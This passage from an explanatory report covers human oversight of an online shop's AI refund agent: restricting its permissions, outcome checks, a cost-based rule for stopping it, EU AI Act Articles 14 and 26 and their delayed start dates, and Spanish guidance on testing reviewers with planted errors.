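When *narrowing permissions*, the shop should restrict the kinds of task in which the faults occur. If most of the new failures involve partial refunds, the agent can prepare those for a person to issue and continue to handle full refunds alone. The restriction is easy to reverse, so the shop can impose it as soon as an audit or a CUSUM chart shows a rise in failures, before anyone has found the cause. But it gives reviewers more work, which may lower their catch rate.

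*Outcome checks*, such as the nightly search for missing refund records, are the remedy when the agent and the reviewers perform as usual but faults stay hidden for months.

*Stopping* the agent makes sense when the faults that get through cost more than the agent saves. If the agent saves $40,000 a month in staff time and each approved fault costs $150 in complaints and lost business, it loses money once more than about 267 faults a month get through. The comparison should allow for the mistakes staff would make if they did the work instead. A single failure can also justify stopping if it is severe and irreversible, such as the deletion of customer records, because waiting for enough failures to calculate a reliable average would mean letting it happen again.

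After stopping the agent, the shop still has to search its past refunds for customers who weren't paid, because stopping it doesn't fix the 1,920 faults that remain hidden.

The levels in the table are illustrative, and real measurements are less certain and sometimes arrive weeks late. The shop should write down its own limits and who has the authority to act on them in advance, because a bad month is easy to explain away afterward.

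### What EU law requires

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, which include certain safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I and uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. An online shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both categories.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

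The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use these systems to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new schedule covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain both articles. The European Parliament and the Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

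The same regulation softened a broader duty on providers and users of AI systems, who previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development.

#### No duty to measure reviewers

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum catch rate or requires companies to measure their catch rate. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias.

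Non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) comes closer to recommending a test. It suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs and the company analyses how people respond. For example, the company might have an insulin system propose an unsuitable dose and check whether the doctor corrects it. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

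Testing reviewers outside the live queue is a sensible precaution for insulin, but it may miss everyday complacency. A dummy refund can do no harm, so it can go in the live queue.

A technical standard could require companies to test overseers, as EU airports already test baggage screeners. AESIA's guidance refers to a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. But by October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the others.
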